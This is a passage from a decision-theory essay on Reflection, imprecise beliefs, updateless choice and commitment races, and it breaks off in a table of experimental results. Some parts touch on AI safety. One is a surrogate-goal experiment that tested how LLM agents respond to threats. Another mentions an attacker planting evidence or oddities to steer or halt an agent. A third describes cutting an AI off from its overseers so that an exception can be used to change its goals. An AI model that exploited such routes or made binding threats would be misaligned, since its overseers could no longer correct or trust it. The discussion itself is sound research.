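Bas van Fraassen used similar bets in 1984 to defend a principle called Reflection. Under this principle, an agent's present probability for a claim, on the supposition that its later probability will be r, should also be r. It follows that its present confidence should equal the average of its possible later confidences, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that conditionalizes on exclusive and exhaustive findings meets this requirement automatically. Before the test, the database agent's expected later confidence is 0.875 × 0.977 + 0.125 × 0.36 = 0.9, which equals its present confidence. With the faulty rule, the average would be 0.96.

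*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) defends Reflection without the earlier appeal to bets. At 6 p.m. a weather forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain, which she will update overnight. If every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning forecast below 20 per cent, something is wrong with her method, because the evening forecast should be a fair estimate of the morning one.

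Yet *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible. The database agent should not raise its confidence to 0.96 now merely because it expects to overreact later. Briggs collects cases where an agent can foresee a change of belief but should not defer to it. In one, a person is about to take a drug that will make them 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. They should not now lower their confidence that they are eating spaghetti to 10 per cent.

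Briggs also borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius in which Reflection fails even for a traveller whose memory nobody tampers with. Monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the traveller's memories with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path can see the mountains and is certain of the route, but on arrival will be only half sure, because the memories would be the same either way.

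Misleading evidence also causes trouble. A magician called Persi is so persuasive that he will convince you he knows how a coin landed. You now think there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, and that otherwise he will name a side at random. If he says heads, you should be 95 per cent sure that it landed heads, but you foresee that you will be certain. You would then pay 97 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, although you now think the bet would be worth only 95 cents in that case. An attacker who plants false evidence for an AI agent is likewise trying to make it more confident than it should be.

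Van Fraassen replies that some foreseen states do not count as the person's own opinions. Someone who repeats what a hypnotist has planted in them is no more expressing an opinion than someone talking in their sleep. In milder cases, he thinks a rational person should commit to changing their mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism and knows they will soon have that deficiency. The scientist should discount any new sympathy for materialism, just as people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains learn to discount the extra pain when the chilblains get worse.

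Briggs would restrict Reflection to agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. An agent that is nearly certain of this should come close to obeying the principle. On this view, the Dutch book against an agent that plans to violate conditionalization shows that the agent is incoherent, while the Dutch book against an agent that violates Reflection may show only that it has sensible doubts about itself.

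Resolute choice is useful when these doubts arise. Van Fraassen describes a diner who will feel fit to drive home after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy. A naive diner plans to decide after the meal, and then drives. A sophisticated diner hands over the car keys beforehand. A resolute diner decides beforehand to take a taxi, and does so despite feeling fit to drive. The diner can object to the later belief in advance, for reasons the diner will also accept when sober again. But a resolute diner must be able to tell the effect of wine from real news, such as that a guest needs to get to hospital and no taxi is available.

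### An urn of unknown composition

An agent can also come into conflict with its plan because its beliefs are imprecise, meaning that it uses a set of probabilities instead of one. For example, an agent might bet on the urn described earlier, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent judges each bet by its worst expected value across the urn's possible compositions. A winning bet pays $100.

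Before the draw, a bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the composition. A bet on "red or yellow" might win with probability as low as 1/3, if none of the balls are yellow. The agent therefore values the first bet at $66.67 and the second at $33.33, and prefers the first.

Now it learns that the ball is not yellow. The first bet has become a bet on black and the second a bet on red. If the urn has b black balls, the chance of black is now b/(30 + b), which could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1. At worst, the bet on black is worth nothing and the bet on red is worth $33.33, so the ranking has reversed.

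Suppose the agent can choose between the bets either before or after learning whether the ball is yellow. A naive agent waits, intending to choose black, but then chooses red. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it values waiting at only $33.33 in advance and would pay up to $33.33 to choose before learning anything. A resolute agent waits and chooses black, even though it now knows only that there may be black balls in the urn. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad* that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision rules.

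#### Restricting the beliefs

One repair, from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, is to require the agent's set of probabilities to be rectangular. In the urn example, if the agent allows some probability of yellow and some probability of black given "not yellow", its set must also include a distribution that combines the two. The agent can then apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and evaluate the tree from its end, and the worst-case rule will give consistent answers.

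The urn does not satisfy this condition. It could have no yellow balls or no black balls, but not both, because 60 of its 90 balls are black or yellow. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add the impossible case where both colors are missing. "Black or yellow" then has a worst case of zero, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never switches. This makes the agent consistent, but it now allows the chance of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, ignoring the fact that exactly a third of the balls are red.

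Removing probabilities from the set instead is no better here. The chance of red is the chance of "not yellow" multiplied by the chance of red given "not yellow". If the agent may combine any allowed value of one with any allowed value of the other, the product can stay at 1/3 only if each has a single allowed value. The agent would then need exact probabilities for all three colours, so its beliefs would no longer be imprecise.

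A rectangular set also suits only the observations the agent built it for. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* explains that Epstein and Schneider had to limit what an agent might learn, because their strong form of dynamic consistency would otherwise reduce the theory to expected utility. This repair works best when a designer knows in advance what an agent will observe and in what order.

#### Changing the updating

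Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the agent's initial beliefs and change how it updates them. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the probabilities in its set. It chooses these so that the planned act still looks best, and the choice depends on its preferences, the observation and the options it had when it planned.

In the urn example, the agent planned to bet on black if the ball was not yellow. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it could keep only the compositions with at least 30 black balls. Black then has a worst-case chance of 1/2 and red a worst-case chance of 1/3, so the agent still prefers black. If both bets instead lose when the ball is yellow, red is worth $33.33 in advance and black is worth nothing, so the agent plans to bet on red. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it could keep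 only the compositions with at most 30 black balls, and it would still prefer red.

The agent has received the same evidence about the same urn, but it ends up with different beliefs because of what a yellow ball would have paid. This violates separability, as Machina's theory does. Like Machina's agent, this one needs no willpower, but it must remember its original options. A critic can also object that the agent fits its beliefs to its plan, when one reason to gather evidence is to find out whether the plan is good. Epstein and Schneider's agent can forget its plan and solve the rest of the tree afresh, but in this example it had to give up something it knew.

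### Possibilities missing from the tree

Both repairs assume that the agent has listed everything that might happen. The database agent considered a sound backup and an unsound one, but not a perfect copy of the wrong customer's data. It cannot conditionalize on this discovery because it had no prior probability for it. It also cannot use Good's theorem to decide whether to look for such surprises, since the theorem requires a full list of possible findings. Decision theorists call becoming aware of a new possibility "awareness growth."

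In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent moves some probability to the new possibility and keeps the ratios among the old possibilities' probabilities fixed. The rule is called "reverse" because if the agent later rules out the new possibility by conditionalizing, it gets its old probabilities back. Richard Bradley has defended a similar condition, under which an agent extends its old opinions to the larger set of possibilities without revising them.

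Suppose the test has passed, and the agent has seen only one record with another customer's name on it. It had given a sound backup a probability of 0.977 and an unsound one 0.023. If it now gives 0.1 to the possibility that all the data belong to someone else, reverse Bayesianism lowers the other two to 0.879 and 0.021. If migrating the wrong customer's data is worth −200, the expected utility of going ahead is

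0.9 × 8.857 − 0.1 × 200 = −12.0,

and the agent should stop. Any probability above about 0.042 would have been enough. But the rule does not determine what probability the new possibility should get, and in this example the decision depends on it.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule itself, because a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones are relative to each other. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Thinking of the party also makes it more plausible that they are just good friends, relative to an affair. Similarly, a stray record might suggest that the backup system mixes up files, which would make an unsound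 backup more likely relative to a sound one.

A defender of Karni and Vierø can split the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then conditionalizes on the stray record. This works well for the database, where the agent has seen something new. It is less convincing for the party, because the friend offered no new facts, only an explanation you had missed.

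An agent can also suspect that its list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents that give some probability to an outcome they can't yet describe. The agent also has to give this outcome a utility without knowing what it is. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can still learn which situations tend to surprise them. A database agent that has met something unlisted in one migration out of twenty has reason to expect more surprises at about that rate, even if it can't say what they will be.

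### When the tree proves wrong

A naive agent handles a surprise most easily, because it solves the problem afresh anyway. But it does so with whatever beliefs the surprise has left it with, and it has no earlier judgement to check them against. It may also drop parts of the old plan that are still sound. If it had planned to keep the old copy until somebody had checked the new one, the discovery gives it no reason to change that. Yet it will keep the old copy only if doing so still comes out best in its new calculation.

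A sophisticated agent cannot apply backward induction to a branch it has not thought of, but it can still prepare for surprises in general by preferring steps it can undo. Suppose keeping the old copy for another week means a loss of 0.5, and one migration in twenty brings a surprise that causes a loss of 40 without the copy and none with it. Keeping the copy then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should keep it. This calculation assumes that the agent will respond well when the surprise comes. If the agent doubts that it will, it can precommit by giving someone else the only permission to erase the old copy.

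A resolute agent first has to decide what its plan was. If the plan was the sentence "migrate if the test passes", the agent will migrate even another customer's data. If the plan covered only the cases the agent had considered, it doesn't apply to this one, and the agent can make a new plan without breaking any resolution. Verbeek restricts dynamic consistency to plans without unforeseen information, which supports the second reading. An agent can also ask what it would have planned if it had thought of the case beforehand. It would plainly have planned to stop if the data belonged to another customer. In harder cases, the agent has to estimate the probability it would have given to something it had never considered, and its present beliefs may distort the estimate.

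The agent can avoid some of this by ending its plan with a branch such as "if anything happens that is not on this list, stop and report it". This is a reconsideration trigger, a condition set in advance under which an agent stops following its plan and deliberates again or lets someone else do so. The agent does not need to predict the surprise, but it has to recognize one. An agent that reads only the test result will see a pass, which is on the list, and go ahead. An agent that reads every record will find small oddities in most jobs, and may stop so often that it finishes few of them. Anyone who wants to halt the agent can also plant an oddity.

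A resolution about a kind of event can cover cases that a list of specific events leaves out. Alex did not foresee the three strangers, but he could have resolved that morning not to pay anyone for a different computer. If he had kept to that, he would still have his original computer and all his money, but he would also have turned away a fourth stranger who offered him a far better computer for a dollar.

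## Commitments that other agents can predict and exploit

If Alex's three strangers had known that he had resolved never to pay for a different computer, they would probably not have made their offers. But someone who knows an agent's plan can also exploit it, as the attacker did by tampering with unsound backups because the database agent migrated after every pass. In both cases, other people respond to what the agent would do, even at choice points it never reaches, so the agent has to judge a plan partly by the responses it provokes.

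### Parfit's hitchhiker

Carlsmith's example of the desert traveller comes from a problem by Derek Parfit. A selfish driver who is good at reading people will rescue the traveller only if he expects to be paid afterwards. The traveller has no money until they reach town, where nobody can make them pay. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the fare costs 1.

A naive traveller sincerely plans to pay, but once in town they would reconsider, see that paying brings them nothing, and keep the money. A driver who predicts this leaves them behind, though one who judged only their sincerity would rescue them and lose his fare. A sophisticated traveller and the driver both know that the traveller would not pay, so the traveller also stays in the desert unless they can bind themselves to paying. A resolute traveller gets the ride, pays, and ends up with 999.

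Paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. If he predicts correctly with probability q, a traveller who would pay can expect 999q, and one who would not can expect 1,000(1 − q). The first is larger whenever q is above about 0.5003.

Now suppose the traveller was unconscious when the driver found them, and he judged from their face that they would pay. When they wake up in town, he asks for the fare. A resolute traveller has no plan to keep because they never made one. An updateless traveller pays, because they follow the policy that would have looked best before any of this happened.

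### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You first hear of this arrangement when you learn the result, so you never had a chance to consider it without knowing how the coin landed. You will never meet Omega again.

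Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. If Omega's predictions are right with probability q, paying is the better policy in advance whenever q is above 0.505.

Nesov notes that someone who heard about the deal beforehand could sign a contract that would cost them $1,000 if they refused to pay. This is impossible in the original problem, because Omega appears only after the coin has landed.

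| Approach | Hitchhiker | Mugging, if told before the toss | Mugging, if told only after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Stays in the desert | Plans to pay, then refuses | Refuses |
| Sophisticated | Stays in the desert unless it can bind itself | Binds itself if it can, otherwise refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute | Gets the ride and pays | Pays | Has no plan to keep, so refuses |
| Updateless | Gets the ride and pays | Pays | Pays |

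Resolute and updateless choice differ only in the last column. A resolute agent acts on a judgement it once made, while an updateless agent acts on one it would have made. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) extends the problem to mathematics by replacing the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. The digit could never have been different, but an agent that has not calculated it can still give odd and even a probability of one half each. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it will pay even after learning that the digit went against it.

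### The case for updateless choice

Defenders of paying start from the average gain of $4,950. People who would pay do better on average than people who would not, and being someone who would pay means paying when the coin lands tails. A reply to Nesov's post gave a more familiar example. A lottery has two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000, and a friend buys one for you with $100 of their own while you are out. The ticket loses. Most people would feel that they owed the friend $100. Other readers objected that you have a continuing relationship with your friend, and that the friend would probably have given you the winnings whether or not you would have repaid a loss.

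Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, points out in a comment on Soto's essay that a sophisticated agent that could rewrite itself before the toss would turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent has no reason to make this change.

Like resolute agents, updateless agents don't need to avoid information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, describes learning as reacting to news the way one's past self would have wanted.

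### A starting point that never learns

The obvious objection is that after tails, the agent knows it will not receive the $10,000, so anyone who accepts time-slice rationality will see no reason to pay. Updateless choice also has internal problems because it depends entirely on the prior, the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything.

Another reply to Nesov introduced No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better if p is above about a third. Nesov's problem stipulates that you meet Omega, but an agent in the world has to estimate these probabilities.

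Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a more troubling example. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, still based on the first coin flip. If that coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. From the prior, each payment looks as good as the first, so an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 on a possibility that it ruled out on the first day.

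Demski also imagines Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such deals on Earth. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 1 per cent chance of being born there and receiving $500,000 for having that policy. Under that prior, the policy of refusing has an expected value of $5,000, while paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses Omega, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth. A designer cannot simply leave such possibilities out, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its designer did not foresee.

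"Open-minded" versions of updateless choice let the agent revise its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) applies this to awareness growth. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best under the corrected prior. Demski would allow more revision. If someone built an AI to act on humanity's prior but couldn't tell which of two candidates that was, they would want the AI to find out and change its policy. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

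In one rule that Demski considers, the agent acts on a prior that lags behind its evidence. At any time, the agent has updated on everything it learned up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. It eventually stops paying Omega for the old coin toss, but Demski hopes that such an agent could still learn to pay when Omega tosses a new coin.

A critic can object that an agent that knows it will update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent this. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own properties.

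### Dividing 100 units

Only Omega makes predictions in Nesov's problem, but matters get worse when two agents can each predict and commit. Suppose they must divide 100 units, and each can either commit to demanding 80 or wait. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| **Wait** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

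An agent that commits instead of waiting gains 30 if the other waits and loses 20 if the other commits, so committing is better when the other's chance of committing is below 0.6. If each commits with probability 0.6, neither can gain by changing its strategy. Both then commit 36 per cent of the time, and each gets 32 on average, compared with the 50 each would get if both waited.

If one agent sees that the other has already committed, it will settle for 20, so each wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race and argues that agents that care only about future consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They make threats whenever the victim might give in, and they give in to any threat that is credible enough.

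Winning this race depends little on which agent acts earlier, because an agent that works out what its rival will demand and adjusts to it has in effect moved second. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first learning of the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

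Well-meant commitments can clash too. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but use slightly different standards of fairness. One treats any offer below 50 units as bullying and the other any offer below 55, so they need 105 units to avoid a fight but have only 100. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a clash caused by delay, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

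Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AIs might end up in such fights even if people seldom do. People cannot bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might do it by altering its code, and a sufficiently powerful AI may care less about its reputation. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent agent could avoid outside influence by committing before it simulates its rival. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

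#### Why updatelessness does not end the race

Soto disagrees with people who expect superintelligent agents to avoid these clashes by being updateless. An updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior, so two updateless agents that each think the other has less than a 0.6 chance of committing will both commit, and both get nothing. Soto thinks this reflects a general trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about a rival can avoid a clash, but this also gives the rival a way to control the agent.

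If the agent learned everything and then decided which facts to use, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned, and a rival could exploit this dependence in the same way. Soto considers it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent agents will settle on the same form of updatelessness, or that they will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

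A commenter proposed that the agent should offer a fair split and refuse unfair demands just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. In the division game, refusing a demand for 80 only 40 per cent of the time is enough, because the rival can then expect 48 (0.6 × 80), which is less than the 50 it would get by waiting. Soto replies that the rival may have its own idea of fairness and may punish anyone whose idea is too different.

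Open-minded agents face a further risk, which Macé and colleagues illustrate with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. For Alice, one of the drivers, a crash is worth −10, swerving while the other driver keeps going is worth −1, and keeping going while the other swerves is worth 0. Her opponent can predict her policy perfectly. If her policy is never to swerve, an ordinary opponent will swerve, but a "crazy" one will keep going whatever she does. If opponents are crazy with probability p, never swerving is worth −10p. A policy of swerving is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent will then keep going. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

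Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents and plans never to swerve. An ordinary opponent who knows that she is open-minded can keep going to make her realize that some drivers are crazy. If she then thinks she should have given this a probability above 1/10 from the start, she swerves. He would have swerved if Alice were closed-minded, but she would then have crashed into an opponent who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the agent's revised prior and safe from this kind of manipulation, and they would accept the manipulation.

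### What each approach invites

Threats work in a similar way. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves a local market. Suppose that leaving would gain Alice $400 and cost Bob $400, and that the advertisements would cost him $1,000. If the agent gives in with probability g, Alice expects to gain $400g and to spend $100(1 − g), so the threat is worth making if g is above 0.2.

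An agent that always gives way therefore attracts threats, and each one costs Bob $400. If Alice knows that the agent never gives way, she has no reason to threaten it. But she may not know or believe this, or she may have already bound herself to carry out the threat. If the probability that she makes a threat anyway and carries it out is m, never giving way costs Bob $1,000 × m on average, so it is the better policy only if m is below 0.4.

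A naive agent may plan never to give way, but once it receives a threat, conceding $400 looks better than losing $1,000. Anyone who understands this can ignore its stated policy. They can also make further threats, because each time the agent concedes, it may expect to refuse the next demand. A naive agent is therefore vulnerable to repeated extortion as well as money pumps, and it loses deals that depend on other people believing its promises.

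A sophisticated agent predicts that it will concede to a threat, so it will accept a loss to bind itself if it gets the chance before the threat arrives. Once the threat is in place, it concedes just as a naive agent does. Rivals therefore have a reason to commit first. A sophisticated agent can also miss out on cooperation that would benefit everyone, as a game from Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* shows. Told as a story about two firms, A decides whether to start a joint project, B decides whether to invest or pull out, and A then decides whether to share the profits or keep them. A most wants to keep the profits, then to share them, then never to start, and least of all for B to pull out. B most wants A to share, then for the project never to start, then to pull out, and least of all to invest and get nothing.

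If both firms are naive, each carries on hoping for its favourite outcome, and A keeps the profits. If both are sophisticated, B foresees that A would keep the profits and would pull out, so A never starts. If both are resolute, they go ahead and A shares the profits, which both prefer to not starting. This works only if A turns down its favourite outcome at the last step and B can predict that it will.

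Other agents can exploit a resolute agent because they know what it will do. They can fake the conditions under which it acts, as the attacker did with the backup test, or let it run into a rival that has also committed. An updateless agent also attracts liars. In the comments on Nesov's post, a reader pretending to be Omega said the coin had landed tails and asked everyone for $100. A real offer has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin is tossed, which would cover paying 49 false claimants. But false claims take almost no effort to make, so an agent known to pay every claimant would soon attract more than 49.

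### Conditional commitments and exit penalties

A conditional commitment takes effect only if the other side takes a specified action. In the division game, an agent could demand 80 unless it finds that the other agent has also committed, in which case it backs down. Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this may fail because a rival that knows the agent will back down does best by committing unconditionally, which earns the rival 80.

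A better condition refers to the other agent's program. Suppose each agent runs a program that waits if the other is running the same program and demands 80 otherwise. Two such agents get 50 each. Neither has a reason to switch, because committing unconditionally would lead to a clash and get it 0, and always waiting would get it 20. However, each must be able to read the other's program before its own commitment takes effect, and both must have chosen the same program. Two agents with different ideas of a fair split would treat each other as cheats and get nothing. A shared waiting period before any commitment becomes binding would help agents read each other's programs in time, but it would not help them choose the same one.

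An agent can leave its commitment by paying an exit penalty, as in the contract Nesov describes. In the hitchhiker case, any penalty larger than the fare is enough to hold the agent to its commitment. In the division game, an agent in a clash can gain 20 by backing down, so a penalty of 30 would hold it to its demand but a penalty of 15 would not. If the clash turned out to be a war in which the agent would lose 100 more than expected, it would pay the 30 and withdraw. The penalty therefore keeps the commitment firm in ordinary cases but lets the agent escape a disaster. A rival can exploit this by making the clash more destructive, and two agents that could both withdraw may each hold out in the hope that the other goes first. The penalty should also not go to the rival, who would then profit from forcing the agent out.

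### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Other proposals leave each side's demands as they are and make conflict between them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what a person cares about.

Bob could have his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. If the agent gives in 30 per cent of the time, each threat to advertise costs Bob an average of 0.3 × $400 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $820, but each threat to burn money costs him only $120. This works only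 if Alice believes that the agent treats both threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might also make the agent slightly less likely to give in to the threat to advertise.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to both threats in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

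- telling the model about the surrogate goal in its prompt;
- training it on example responses;
- having it detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, each in a separate context;
- the same three steps, with a model specially trained to translate.

The separate contexts matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. Training and the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both did much better than the prompt. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, they changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models.

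The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have since overtaken, and every threat called for a yes or no answer. By default, even the stronger models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so an exploiter would not have needed a credible threat. The researchers had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats.

Agents can also agree to settle a dispute through a substitute game. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2, so 0 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 4.4. Every outcome improves, but the players' preferences among the outcomes stay the same, so one can expect them to play as before. The agreement only requires that others can check afterwards whether both sides kept their promise, so that courts or the players' reputations could enforce it.

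If agents expect a clash to do less harm, they may change what they demand. Center on Long-Term Risk describes an arrangement under which a clash leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the division game, this raises the payoffs from a clash from (0, 0) to (20, 20). If both agents still commit with probability 0.6, their average payoff rises from 32 to 39.2. But an agent that commits now gets at least 20 whatever the other does, so committing is never worse than waiting and is sometimes better. If both respond by always committing, they get 20 each, less than the 32 they averaged before the arrangement.

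For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if it does not encourage higher demands, and how to establish this is an open question. A surrogate goal also arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making other commitments, because an agent that will suffer from the threats has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. An AI that may never change its values without human approval cannot adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach a human. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for that case, but an attacker who could cut the AI off from its overseers might be able to use the exception to change the AI's goals.

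## Laboratory tests of whether people follow their plans

Exploiting an agent, or relying on it, requires knowing whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Economists and psychologists have tried to find this out about people, mostly by giving students small two-stage gambles. Their results disagree, partly because the experiments measure different things.

### Why plans are hard to observe

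In the $1 million tree, naive Rhoda and sophisticated Rhoda both gamble, so an observer who sees only her choice can't tell whether she had expected to gamble. The observer also can't tell resolute Rhoda, who takes the million, from someone who maximizes expected utility and values $5 million only slightly more than $1 million.

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that this method can't show whether people follow their plans, because the question is whether they do what they preferred at the outset. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, ask what one can learn only from the choices people carry out. They show that an existing test for sophisticated present bias is too lenient, because under some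 patterns of prices any record of spending passes it.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, see problems with the obvious solution of asking people for their plans. People have no incentive to answer honestly unless the answer binds them, and if it binds them, the experiment is about precommitment. The question may also prompt people to plan when they otherwise would not have.

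### Choosing before or after the risk

Etchart-Vincent's test is to compare what people choose as they move through a decision tree with what they choose when they must make every decision at the start. If the choices differ, people are not carrying out the plan they would have picked in advance.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) made such a comparison in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. The common ratio effect is the reversal behind Gustafsson's example of the two-stage ticket. Many people prefer a sure £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30.

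Cubitt and his colleagues wanted to know which assumption of expected utility fails when people choose like this, so they tested four principles of dynamic choice. One of these, timing independence, is that people should make the same choice whether they make it before or after an earlier risk has resolved. Raiffa appealed to this principle with the urn. In the experiment, people violated timing independence, which most existing theories include.

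The experimenters gave different trees to different groups so that they could pay real money without assuming any of the principles they were testing. If each person makes many choices and the experimenter pays for one at random, the whole session is itself a large decision tree, and anyone who considers each choice alone is already obeying separability. With separate groups, however, the experimenters never saw any individual break a plan, and could not tell whether people would have predicted their own later choices.

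*When Allais meets Ulysses* tested the same people on several versions of such problems. It found that the size of the probabilities considerably affects whether people treat a two-stage gamble like a single gamble with the same overall chances. How a person behaves in one decision tree may therefore be a poor guide to how they behave in another.

### Pricing whole trees

To solve this, Hey and Lotito asked people what a tree was worth to them as well as what they would do in it. Suppose someone shows the common ratio effect and values a 20 per cent chance of £50 at £9 and a 25 per cent chance of £30 at £7. In one tree, they have a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice between the sure £30 and the gamble for £50. Another tree adds an early exit before the first risk, as in McClennen's example. Those who take it get a 25 per cent chance of £31 and £1 otherwise, which this person values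 at £8.

| Type | Price without the exit | Price with the exit | Behaviour with the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | £9 | £9 | Goes on, then takes the sure £30 |
| Sophisticated | £7 | £8 | Leaves early |
| Resolute | £9 | £9 | Goes on, then gambles for £50 |

Without the exit, naive and sophisticated participants both take the £30 if they reach the choice, but naive participants pay more for the tree because they expect to gamble. Experimenters can therefore infer a participant's plan from the price they pay, without asking for it.

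Fifty students at the University of York priced 12 decision trees and played them out. They bid in groups of five, and the highest bidder for one randomly chosen tree bought it at the second-highest bid. In such an auction, your best bid is exactly what the tree is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay.

The answers were too noisy to read directly. According to Hey and Lotito, people who get the same question twice in experiments like this answer differently about 25 to 35 per cent of the time. They therefore fitted a model to each student's 12 bids and 12 sets of choices. It used rank-dependent expected utility, a formula that weights probabilities as Rhoda's does, and added a random error to each valuation. Under this model, a person who values option A at V_A and option B at V_B chooses A with probability

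e^(sV_A) / (e^(sV_A) + e^(sV_B)),

where s measures how precise the person is. If s = 1 and A is worth £1 more than B, the person chooses A about 73 per cent of the time.

Hey and Lotito fitted each type to each student's answers and chose the type that made those answers most probable. They classified 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Of the 28 who clearly departed from expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. Some of these classifications are uncertain. For example, if the three types are assumed equally likely beforehand, one student was naive with probability 0.63 and sophisticated with probability 0.31.

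### Dividing €40 in two stages

A later experiment found that far more people were resolute. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave 71 students in Rome 27 problems, each with €40 to divide between left and right. A random draw picked a side, and the student lost whatever they had put on the other. The student then divided what remained between left and right again, and a second draw determined how much they kept. The students knew all the probabilities from the start.

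This design adds a myopic type, who treats the first division as if it were the last. In one problem, the chance of left is 0.6 in the first draw and 0.8 in the second if the first comes up left. The researchers calculated what each type would do, assuming that all types are moderately averse to risk and give too much weight to small chances.

| Type | On left at first | On left again, if left comes up |
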